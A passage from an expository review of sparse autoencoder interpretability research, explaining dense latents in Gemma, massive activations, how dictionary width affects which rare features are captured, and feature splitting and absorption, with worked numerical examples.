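| Context-binding | The current topic within a text | More than 75% of changes caused by steering go the right way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on any token's score | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies in these directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share an initial |
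| PCA | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine with that direction above 0.75 |

The AUC measures how well one variable predicts another, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The position test treated full stops as the ends of sentences and line breaks as the ends of paragraphs. The latents seem to depend on more than line breaks, because inserting extra line breaks in the middle of a paragraph didn't change how a paragraph latent behaved.

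It makes sense for a network to represent position on every token, since knowing how long a sentence already is, for instance, helps to predict a full stop. The PCA type is harder to interpret. A pair of opposite features reconstructed most of the direction of greatest variance regardless of the dictionary's width and sparsity, but their activations had no obvious meaning.

The six types together cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The cutoffs are a matter of judgement, and a few latents passed more than one test.

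The types occur at different depths. Latents for sentence position, paragraph position and meaningful words are most common in the early layers, though latents for position in the whole text appear throughout. Context-binding latents are in the middle layers. The number of dense latents rises in the last two layers, as alphabet and nullspace latents appear. The densest latents span similar subspaces across layers 0 to 4, and again across layers 10 to 22, but the subspaces in these two ranges differ from each other and from those in the last few layers.

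### Nullspace latents change how certain the model is

A nullspace latent barely promotes any particular token, but it can change the probability of every token at once. This is possible because of the step before the output matrix, RMSNorm, which rescales the activation vector x to a standard size. Leaving out its learned weights, the score of token t is

scoreₜ = c × (x · uₜ) / ‖x‖

where uₜ is the token's column in the output matrix, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and c is a constant. Some directions have almost no effect on any of the products x · uₜ. Together they form what Sun and colleagues call a quasi-nullspace. Adding activity there leaves the numerator nearly the same but makes x longer, so every score shrinks by the same factor.

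Suppose the part of x outside the nullspace has length 3 and that, when x has no nullspace component, one token has a score of 5 and nine others have a score of 0. The first token's probability is then 94%. If the network adds a nullspace component of length 4, the total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, which multiplies every score by 3/5. The first token's score drops to 3 and its probability to 69%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is, rises from 0.5 to 1.9 bits. Multiplying every score by the same factor changes the probabilities, unlike adding the same amount to every score.

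To find latents of this kind, Sun and colleagues measured how much of each encoder direction at layer 25 lies in the ten directions that the output matrix responds to least. Only 0.4% of the layer's latents passed the 20% cutoff, but three-quarters of these were dense, accounting for 40% of all dense latents in the layer. Neither their activations nor the tokens they promoted most were easy to interpret. These tokens were typically rare in the training data.

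The researchers then removed the information along the direction of each of the most strongly aligned latents and measured the change in entropy on 10,000 tokens of text. Some removals changed entropy much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. One opposite pair had an especially large effect. Its activation correlated strongly with entropy, and removing it made the model's predictions more certain, as in the example above.

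To check whether the effect came from the rescaling, Sun and colleagues removed the pair again but kept the divisor, ‖x‖, at its original value. In the example, the divisor would stay at 5 after the nullspace component was removed, so the scores would not change. In Gemma, the change in entropy became much smaller but did not disappear, so rescaling explains most of the effect for this pair. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, and they speculate that these latents are connected with attention instead.

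Liu and Deng's direct-effect calculation would miss nullspace latents, because the products d · uₜ are close to zero for every token.

### Alphabet latents promote one initial letter

The dense alphabet latents fire on many tokens but have a much narrower effect. At layer 25, 114 latents passed the test for a shared initial, and 21 of them were dense. One that fired on 16% of tokens affected tokens beginning with R, such as "RI" and "rb", and another that fired on 11% affected those beginning with U. Far fewer than 11% of English words begin with U, so this latent must often be active when the next word begins with another letter. It might fire whenever a word beginning with U is one of several plausible continuations. A latent that suppresses a letter could also be active in most contexts where that letter is unlikely.

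Other latents affected tokens with a longer shared beginning, such as "br", "sl" or "cu". These latents had more specific effects and fired less often, on about 0.6% of tokens.

The test uses only the 100 most affected tokens, so it doesn't measure how a latent affects the rest of the vocabulary. Token probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of the R tokens slightly lowers the probability of all the others. The effect is narrow in that the largest changes in score are in one group of tokens.

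### Context-binding latents seem to change meaning between texts

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long, unbroken passages. In one text, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and the latent pointing in the opposite direction was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the first latent was active on passages about healthcare and the second on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register in a computer, which stores whatever the current task requires. The direction would indicate which of two topics is active, and the topics themselves would depend on the text. Its effect would then be narrow within each text but broad across many, like that of Hoang and colleagues' pointer-like features.

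They tested this by steering Gemma. From the beginning of a text of at least 400 tokens, the model generated three continuations, one without steering and one steered towards each latent in the pair. To steer, they removed the model's own activity along the pair and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model then compared each continuation with phrases that had activated each latent, and classified it as matching one of the latents or as unclear.

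The main measure was the share of flips (changes from the unsteered verdict) that went in the intended direction. If steering had no real effect, this share should be about half. It was 81.5% for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for another in layer 12. Each pair in the analysis had at least 40 flips, so chance would rarely produce such high shares.

The phrases in this comparison came from the same text as the continuation. Among the eleven best pairs, the judge called only 2% to 5% of matches unclear. When the phrases came from other texts, that share rose to between 53% and 80%. If a latent always stood for healthcare, phrases from other texts should have helped the judge just as much, so the results are evidence against the latent having a fixed, concrete meaning.

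These results don't rule out a fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise. Sun and colleagues admit this, and note that explanations of any latent can fit one text too closely. When they asked a language model to explain one of these latents from examples in a single text, it gave answers such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series". Examples from several texts led to vague descriptions such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". The steering results favour the register explanation, but Sun and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism behind it.

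### Massive activations can make latents look important

A signal can dominate an autoencoder's training even if it is active on few tokens. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's activation vector is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens. Delisle and Tan studied how such massive activations affect autoencoders for ten language models, and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers lay along a single direction.

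An autoencoder can rebuild one direction in many ways. If a vector has length 10 along a direction v, a latent that points along v can rebuild it with an activation of 10. Two latents that point 80° to either side of v can also rebuild it, with activations of 28.8 each, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK training doesn't favor the first solution if the autoencoder has latents to spare, since it limits the number of active latents and not their strength. Delisle and Tan call the latents in the second solution tiles, and found 38 to 106 of them in each dictionary.

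Tiles distort measurements of importance. In the example, removing both tiles leaves an error of length 10. Removing only one leaves an error of length 28.8, because nothing cancels the remaining tile's sideways part. A tile can therefore appear essential to the model when most of the damage from removing it comes from how the autoencoder divided up the direction. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the most important latents that lay outside the dominant direction. On average, this caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latents.

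If tiles are arbitrary, training again with different random starting weights should produce different ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Adding a penalty on activation strength, which is larger for tiles than for a latent along v, raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. This supports the explanation, although the partly aligned latents grew in number from about 65 to 1,307 rather than being replaced by one well-aligned latent. Most of them now recurred between runs.

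These results don't overturn the findings about dense latents in Gemma. Many tiles are not dense, and the two Gemma 2 models were the least affected of the ten. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the 50 most important latents recurred in other runs. But Sun and colleagues' six types come almost entirely from that model, and researchers who look for these types in GPT-2 or Qwen will have to deal with massive activations first. They can remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction, which raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred to between 73% and 99.5% in the models with the problem.

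### Telling a constant offset from a global feature

An offset is the simplest signal that is active on every input. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large one in π0.5, a model that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. On the physical robot, all of the model's activation vectors shared an offset that made up 88% to 95% of their length. With the offset present, no sparsity penalty strength produced a dictionary with close to 50 active latents per vector. After subtracting the average vector, the researchers obtained dictionaries for the model's main network that used 39 latents at a time on one task and 30 on another, and left about 2% of the variance unexplained.

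An offset is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. The table compares an offset with the stroke thickness from the earlier example and with a made-up massive activation.

| Signal | Density | Variance | Information | Values after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset: always 9 | 100% | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Thickness: 1 to 5, equally often | 100% | 2 | 2.3 bits | −2 to 2 |
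| Massive activation: 1,000 on 1% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 1% | 9,900 | 0.08 bits | 990 or −10 |

Subtracting the mean removes the offset but leaves the variation in thickness, so it distinguishes the two, which density doesn't. Variance doesn't measure information either. The massive activation has almost 5,000 times the variance of thickness, but it only distinguishes one rare kind of input from all the others.

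After the mean is removed, the next step is to check whether the remaining variation predicts anything. In the part of π0.5 that generates movements, the direction of greatest variance accounts for 34% of the total and identifies the command to the robot's hand with an AUC of 1.00, so it is both broad and informative. On one task, however, 61 latents and 3,231 random directions passed the researchers' test for representing something that is true at every action token (a position where the model generates part of the coming movement). A dense latent that predicts a global property perfectly may therefore be only one of many directions that do so.

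In Gemma, Sun and colleagues found a less clear case, a group of dense latents whose directions align with the constant offset in the autoencoder's decoder. These latents might be correcting a poorly fitted offset, or they might represent real changes in the strength of a signal along that direction. Measuring how much their activations vary, and what the variation predicts, would help decide between these explanations.

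Replacing the feature with its mean can test whether the network uses the variation, which prediction alone doesn't show. The replacement removes the variation but keeps any constant offset, so if doing this to thickness changes the output, the network must be using differences in thickness.

A single mean works badly for massive activations. In the table, the massive activation has a mean of 10, a value it never takes, so substituting the mean would disturb every input. If the large value always occurs on the first token, it is better to use one mean for first tokens and another for the rest. The part of π0.5 that generates movements refines each one in ten steps. Its activation vectors differ in size and direction between steps, so Ahmed and colleagues similarly subtracted a separate mean for each step.

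## Why rare features need a wide dictionary

A latent for a rare feature fires on few inputs, so it has fewer chances to reduce an autoencoder's reconstruction error than a latent that fires often. When the number of latents is limited, training therefore tends to leave out the rarest features, and researchers find them only in wider dictionaries.

### The frequency argument

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this idea into a calculation. Suppose feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, always with a strength of 1. If no latent represents it, each appearance adds 1 to the squared error. If one latent represents it, that error disappears and each appearance costs only the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. Averaged over all inputs, the latent lowers the loss by

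pᵢ(1 − λ)

The factor 1 − λ is the same for every feature, so N latents lower the loss the most when they represent the N most frequent features.

For example, suppose a digit classifier has ten features that each mark one digit and appear on 10% of images, and a crossbar feature that appears on 0.2%. The best dictionary with ten or fewer latents has none for the crossbar. The best dictionary with eleven has one, but that latent lowers the average loss by only a fiftieth as much as each of the others.

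The crossbar has no latent only because more frequent features use up the available ones. The sparsity penalty doesn't exclude it, since a latent for a rare feature seldom fires and so seldom incurs the penalty, and pᵢ(1 − λ) is positive however small pᵢ is.

How fast the error falls with width depends on how the frequencies are distributed. Number the features from most to least frequent, and suppose that pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+α), with α above zero. The reconstruction error that remains with N latents is the sum of the frequencies of all the features without one:

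Σ pᵢ over i > N ∝ ∫ i^−(1+α) di from N to ∞ = N^−α / α

The remaining error therefore falls as N^−α. If α is 0.5, using ten times as many latents reduces this error to 10^−0.5, or about 32%, of its previous value. Reducing it to 10% requires a hundred times as many latents. The table shows this for α = 0.5 when the most frequent feature is present on one input in ten.

| Latents | Share of the original error that remains | Frequency of the rarest feature with a latent |
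|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | 1 input in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1 input in 316,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 1 input in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 0.24% | 1 input in 316 million |

Increasing the dictionary from 10,000 latents to 100,000 removes only half a percentage point of the original error, so a researcher who chose the width by average error would probably stop well before the rare features appeared.

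### What the argument assumes

The calculation gives every feature the same strength. If feature i has strength aᵢ instead, each missed appearance adds aᵢ² to the error, so the order depends on pᵢaᵢ² and not on frequency alone. Of the earlier features, B has a strength of 2 on 10% of images, which gives 0.4, and D has a strength of 5 on 0.2%, which gives 0.05. D is 50 times rarer than B, but leaving it out still adds an eighth as much error. Massive activations are rare but so large that they come near the top of the order.

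The argument also assumes that feature directions are at right angles to one another, that each latent represents a single feature, and that training finds the best possible dictionary. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap and that latents can take over parts of one another's roles. They separately treat features that vary continuously, each of which can use up many latents.

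This argument concerns a feature's frequency rather than its breadth. A narrow feature is rare only if its region is rare in the data. A latent that fires only on the word "the" is as narrow as possible when each word counts as a class, but "the" makes up about one English word in twenty, so even a small dictionary would probably have a latent for it. Conversely, a feature for contradictions between witness statements could respond to thousands of different words and still be too rare for a small dictionary. Frequency also depends on the dataset, so a dictionary trained on German postcodes would include the crossbar feature at a smaller width than one trained on American postcodes.

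### Concept coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They compared how often concepts occurred with the width of the dictionaries that had latents for them. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

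| Latents | Share dead | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that ended with the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five latents that were most active on the last token and had Claude explain what each one responded to. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned Feynman only as an example of a mid-20th-century physicist did not count.

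Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements that appear frequently in the training text almost always had a latent, and elements that appear rarely did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In a given dictionary, the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

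For each dictionary, the researchers found the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent. This frequency was always slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, or a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

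This pattern fits the idea that frequent features get latents first, but it doesn't fit α = 0.5. The number of alive latents rises about 11-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so with α = 0.5 the frequency of the rarest feature that gets a latent should fall about 39-fold. An 11-fold fall corresponds to an α close to 0. When α is 0, the frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. Templeton and colleagues speculate that there is a connection with this law.

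The difference matters because the benefit of extra width depends on α. If α were 0 and the network had a billion features, 10 million latents would leave about 22% of the error, and 100 million would still leave about 11%. The remaining error would no longer fall as a power of N. Michaud and colleagues say they don't know the true distribution of feature frequencies in real networks, so the figure of 32% is an illustration. The four categories don't settle the question either, because names of animals and vegetables may have a different distribution from features for grammar or computer code.

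### How far to trust the billion-latent estimate

The estimate extrapolates the pattern to about 80 times as many alive latents as the largest dictionary had, and it relies on a rough measure of frequency. The researchers counted a concept by searching the text for its name with a space on either side, so they counted every "lead" as the metal, including the verb in "lead the way". They also missed passages that describe a concept without naming it, where a latent might still fire.

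The test for dead latents would also have to change, because a sample of 10 million tokens would miss almost every latent that fires once in a billion tokens. Some of the 22 million "dead" latents in the largest dictionary may just be rare, so the count of 12 million live latents may be too low.

Training a dictionary with a billion alive latents would also take a lot of computation. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an autoencoder has to see each feature a fixed number of times, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation is proportional to the number of latents, N, times the amount of data, so it would grow roughly as N². Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much computation, even if the share of dead latents stayed the same.

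The study also can't separate the effect of the autoencoders' training data from the effect of Claude's, because the two datasets closely resemble each other. If a concept is rare in both, the dictionary may lack a latent for it because the feature seldom appeared during the autoencoder's training, or because Claude never learned a separate feature for that concept.

A dictionary with no latent for a concept may still represent it with a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could identify with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Such combinations can cover many concepts, since 20 features that are each on or off have more than a million combinations. Some of the missing London boroughs could therefore be represented by combinations of broader latents.

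This could happen in two ways. Claude might itself represent a borough as a combination of broader features, so a wider dictionary would have no separate borough feature to find. Or Claude might have a separate direction for the borough, which the dictionary approximates with broader latents. In the second case, we would expect a larger reconstruction error on text about that borough than on text about boroughs that have their own latents. The search for latents did not measure this error.

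A wider dictionary can split existing latents into finer ones, and it can also add concepts that seem to be missing from a narrower one. Near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes. The smallest dictionary had nothing similar there, and its nearest latents seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

### Narrow dictionaries on data with known features

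Nobody has a complete list of Claude's features, so the study could check only concepts the researchers thought to look for. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The most frequent feature has a base probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. On average, 34 features are active in each vector.

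Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features in their benchmark, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained five autoencoder designs on 200 million samples each, matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, and computed the latent's F1 score as a detector for that feature.

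The best design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. It trains nested dictionaries together so that the first latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. Classifiers trained with the true labels on the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974, so the activation vectors contained the information needed to detect at least the frequent features. The labels gave the classifiers an advantage, but the comparison shows that the autoencoders could have done better on many features.

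The 4,096 latents don't match the 4,096 most valuable features and ignore the rest as cleanly as the frequency argument implies. One reason is that a latent can reduce the error by mixing features. Suppose feature 2 is present on half of the inputs where feature 1 is present, and nowhere else, and there is only one latent for both. The latent fires at a fixed strength whenever feature 1 is present. If it adds d₁ to the reconstruction, it rebuilds feature 1 perfectly but misses feature 2, so the average squared error on those inputs is 0.5. If it adds d₁ + ½d₂ instead, it no longer matches either feature, but it is off by only half of d₂ on each of those inputs, and the average squared error falls to 0.25.

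A dictionary with too few latents can therefore distort the latents for frequent features as well as leave out rare features. A low reconstruction error doesn't rule this out. Matching Pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, had the best reconstruction in the benchmark, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved but its match with the features got worse.

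The F1 of 0.88 doesn't measure coverage either, because it is an average over latents. With 4,096 latents, at least 12,288 of the features have no latent of their own, and these omissions don't lower the score. The benchmark's rarest features also aren't very rare by the standards of language. A feature with a probability of 0.0005 appears about 100,000 times in 200 million samples, whereas one that occurs once in 12 million appears about 17 times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn that they had to guess the number of features and the strength of the correlations, because nobody knows these for a real model.

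### One latent for every feature is not enough

Training a dictionary with as many latents as features can show whether width alone solves the problem. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, using 16,384 latents and a slightly modified version of the benchmark. They compared their new method, BeFOND, with existing designs, training each on about 200 million samples. They then matched latents to features one to one and computed the average F1 for the rarest quarter of the features.

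| Method | F1 on the rarest quarter | Dead latents out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.52 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.73 | 570 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 or 1 |

The ordinary designs did badly on rare features even though there was a latent available for each one, partly because some latents were dead. In the JumpReLU dictionary about half the latents were dead, so at most about half the features could have their own latent. Some dead latents in Claude's dictionaries are just latents for rare features, but these cannot be, because even the benchmark's rarest feature should appear about 500 times in the test's million samples.

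Researchers can keep latents alive by resampling, which resets a dead latent to point towards something the dictionary fails to rebuild, or by guaranteeing every latent a chance to fire in each batch. Vafaii and colleagues trained improved versions of three designs with these methods, a learning rate that decreased late in training, and different sparsity targets. F1 on the rarest quarter rose from 0.19 to 0.73 for JumpReLU, from 0.30 to 0.59 for BatchTopK and from 0.41 to 0.85 for Matryoshka. Each improved version had between 367 and 504 dead latents. These figures come from one run per design, but the gains are large, so a weak result from a wide dictionary may be due more to its training than to the limits of autoencoders.

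Keeping latents alive isn't enough to detect rare features. The ReLU dictionary had only 149 dead latents, but its F1 was 0.52, and improved versions of the other designs scored higher with more dead latents. Many of the ReLU dictionary's latents must have fired without reliably detecting a rare feature.

The ranking of designs also changes with width. Matching Pursuit, whose latents matched the features poorly in the 4,096-latent benchmark, did better on rare features here than any unmodified ordinary design. Its tendency to mix features may do less harm when there are enough latents for every feature. The two experiments used different settings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

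### Rare features learn slowly

Rare features also learn slowly. Let φ be the current direction of a latent and φ* the correct direction for its feature. Suppose the latent already fires on the right inputs, and that no other latent interferes. If the feature is present on a fraction ρ of inputs, the average update under ordinary gradient descent is

dφ/dt = −ηρ(φ − φ*)

where η is the learning rate. The error φ − φ* then shrinks as e^(−ηρt), so the time it takes to halve is proportional to 1/ρ. In the benchmark, a feature with a probability of 0.0005 takes 800 times as long as one with a probability of 0.4.

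Most autoencoders train with Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For a rare feature, the average gradient is proportional to ρ and the typical size is proportional to √ρ, so the average update is proportional to √ρ. Vafaii and colleagues prove, for an idealised case in which the activations are known, that the slowest direction still takes at least √800 (about 28) times as long as the fastest.

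BeFOND uses natural gradients, which measure an update by how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities rather than its weights. This in effect divides out ρ, so BeFOND learns rare and common features at the same rate. The proof assumes that the activations stay fixed during the update and that the model's prior estimate of how often features fire together is correct.

BeFOND also differs from the ordinary designs because it has no encoder. It computes each input's activations over several steps in which overlapping latents compete. If one latent already explains part of the input, the evidence for the others weakens. Some of BeFOND's advantage could come from this competition rather than from faster learning.

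An experiment with different combinations of the two components suggests that the learning rule matters a great deal. With natural gradients for both the activations and the directions, F1 on the rarest quarter of features reached 0.28 after 1,000 updates. Two versions that learned the directions by ordinary gradient descent, one of which kept natural gradients for the activations, still scored lower after 100,000 updates. The researchers tuned each version separately, so other settings also differ, but a hundredfold difference in the number of updates is hard to attribute to those settings alone.

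The comparison with other designs used equal amounts of data but not equal computing time. In the researchers' measurements on a language model, BeFOND took about 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. BatchTopK could have trained on many more samples in the same time.

Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 16,384 and 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using about 50 million tokens. They measured how accurately a single latent could classify text, averaged over 113 tasks. As width increased 32-fold, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points for BeFOND (from 77.1% to 78.9%), compared with only about 0.6 points for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BeFOND seems to make better use of the extra latents. But these tasks don't measure rare features separately, so the evidence about the rarest quarter of features comes only from artificial data.

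A better learning rule also can't learn a feature from data that never activates it. In a dictionary with 524,288 alive latents, the pattern from Claude 3 Sonnet would put the 50% frequency at about one token in 500,000. A concept with that frequency appears about 100 times in 50 million tokens, while one that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably not appear at all.

### Training on a narrow domain

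A researcher can train the dictionary on data in which the relevant features are more common, instead of widening it. Suppose medical text makes up 1% of a general collection, and a concept occurs only in medical text, once in every 100 million tokens of the collection. In the medical text alone, it occurs once in every million tokens. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary trained only on medical text would need about a million alive latents to include it, instead of 100 million. The feature would also receive updates 100 times as often.

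O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this approach on medical questions and answers. They combined six public data sets into about 195,000 examples with roughly 50 million tokens, and about 183,000 of these examples were multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of two models, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B and seven widths from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents for Gemma 2 9B. They compared these dictionaries with general ones from Gemma Scope.

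The medical dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general dictionaries at every level of sparsity. O'Neill and colleagues also report that the model kept more of its ability to predict text when the medical dictionaries' reconstructions were inserted, and that a linear formula could predict less of the remaining error from the original activations. This predictable error may come from features that the dictionary has missed. The medical dictionaries' latents included ones for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis.

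The improvement more likely comes from medical features not having to compete for latents with features for everything else, as they do in a general dictionary. It probably doesn't come from seeing more medical text. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B used billions of tokens, and the ones in Vafaii and colleagues' comparison used 4 to 8 billion. If 1% of the latter were medical, that would be 40 to 80 million medical tokens, about as many as the medical study used.

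The format of the data may also explain part of the improvement. The researchers put all their examples into the same layout of questions, options and answers, so that the dictionary would need few latents for differences in structure. The medical dictionaries therefore had an advantage on any text with this layout. Training a dictionary on law or history exams in the same layout, and testing it on the medical questions, would show how much of the gain comes from the medical content.

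O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Better reconstruction alone can't show this, because a feature that is rare within medicine still contributes little to the average error. Their largest dictionary had about a million latents and was trained on 49 million tokens, so a disease that appears once in a million medical tokens would have appeared only about 49 times.

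Restricting the data also changes which features a dictionary can find. If Gemma has a feature that is active at a constant strength on all medical text and on nothing else, a dictionary trained on general text would have a latent for it, as long as medical text is common enough. On medical text alone, the feature never varies, so an autoencoder trained only on that text can include it in the constant offset instead of giving it a latent.

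## When a wider dictionary splits features instead of finding new ones

A dictionary must be wide to capture rare features, but the extra latents don't always capture them. Training can also produce several narrow latents for a feature that a smaller dictionary already covered with one broad latent.

### Splitting

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates splitting with the features pet, cat and dog. Suppose their directions are at right angles, each has a strength of 1, and half the texts are about cats and half about dogs. Every activation vector is then either pet + cat or pet + dog. The table compares dictionaries with one, two and three latents.

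| Latents | Directions | Squared error | Active latents per text | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly pet, with some cat and dog | 0.5 | 1 | 1.22λ |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 0 | 1 | 1.41λ |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 0 | 2 | 2λ |

The single latent fires on every text, so it has the same firing breadth as the pet feature. With two latents, the error disappears, but the broad latent splits into two, neither of which fires on both kinds of pet.

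With a third latent, the dictionary could represent the three features separately, but the L1 penalty would still favour the pair. A latent that points along pet + cat needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild the vector, while separate latents for pet and cat need activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but it also benefits from the pair, which uses only one of the k latents that can be active at once and leaves another free to represent something else in the text.

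Each of the two latents responds to one kind of animal, but the network's pet feature responds to both. Measuring the breadth of either latent would therefore underestimate the breadth of the feature.

### Absorption

In absorption, the broad latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions an example from 2024, in which a dictionary has one latent for tokens that start with L and another for the token "lion".

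Suppose the network represents "lion" as the sum of a first-letter direction and a direction for the word itself, each with strength 1. If a separate latent fires for each direction, the two latents add 2λ to the loss. If the lion latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the whole vector alone, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The L latent still fires on "lamp" and "lake" but not on "lion". For any positive strengths s and t, the penalty falls from λ(s + t) to λ√(s² + t²).

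Each narrow latent that a wider dictionary adds can create another such gap. Absorption lowers the penalty slightly each time the word appears, so common words are especially good candidates for it. The L latent still fires only on tokens that start with L, so its precision can stay perfect while its recall falls.

Absorption also distorts measurements of effect breadth. Ablating the L latent on "lion" removes no information, so a researcher might conclude that the first letter doesn't matter there. Ablating the lion latent removes information about both the word and its first letter, so it seems to have a broader effect than a feature for the word alone would.

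### Many latents on one continuous feature

A feature that varies continuously can take up far more latents than a category such as pets. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on points around a circle, which could represent the time of day or the date within a year. They used dictionaries of several widths, including 4, 8 and 24 latents. The latents tiled the circle, each firing on an arc, and the arcs became shorter as the number of latents grew.

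Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to rebuild every point exactly. Most points need two of them, though, and their activations add up to 4/π, or 1.27, on average. If n latents are evenly spaced and have ideal activations, the average total is

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

which is 1.05 for 8 latents and 1.006 for 24. The reconstruction was already perfect with four latents, so the other 20 only reduce the sparsity penalty. Each of the 24 would have a narrow tuning curve, but together they represent a single two-dimensional feature.

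This matters for rare features because the circle's extra latents could have gone to them instead. Michaud and colleagues worked out how an ideal autoencoder would divide N latents among many features. As in the earlier argument about discrete features, feature i occurs with a frequency pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+α). The difference is that every feature is now continuous, and its loss falls gradually, as n^−β, when it has n latents. The autoencoder minimises

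Σ pᵢ nᵢ^−β, with Σ nᵢ = N

At the best division, one more latent would reduce the loss by the same amount wherever it went. This means that pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β) is the same for every feature that has latents, so

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is below α, γ is above 1, and the sum of i^−γ over all features is finite. The most frequent features then keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes. The last feature the dictionary finds is the one with about one latent. Setting nᵢ to 1 gives the number of features found:

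features found ∝ N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. With ten times as many latents, the number of features found grows by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3, and with a hundred times as many it grows by a factor of about 40. The most frequent feature takes about 22% of the latents. If β is above α, extra latents for frequent features soon bring little benefit, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N, as it does for discrete features.

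A single continuous feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a numerical simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most frequent feature continuous and all the others discrete. When β was far below α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Each discrete feature needs only one latent, so about 97 million latents went to the continuous feature.

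### Whether real dictionaries do this

The simulation assumes that the loss on the continuous feature keeps falling as the feature gets more latents. Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial features with different shapes. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss did fall slowly. The higher-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions.

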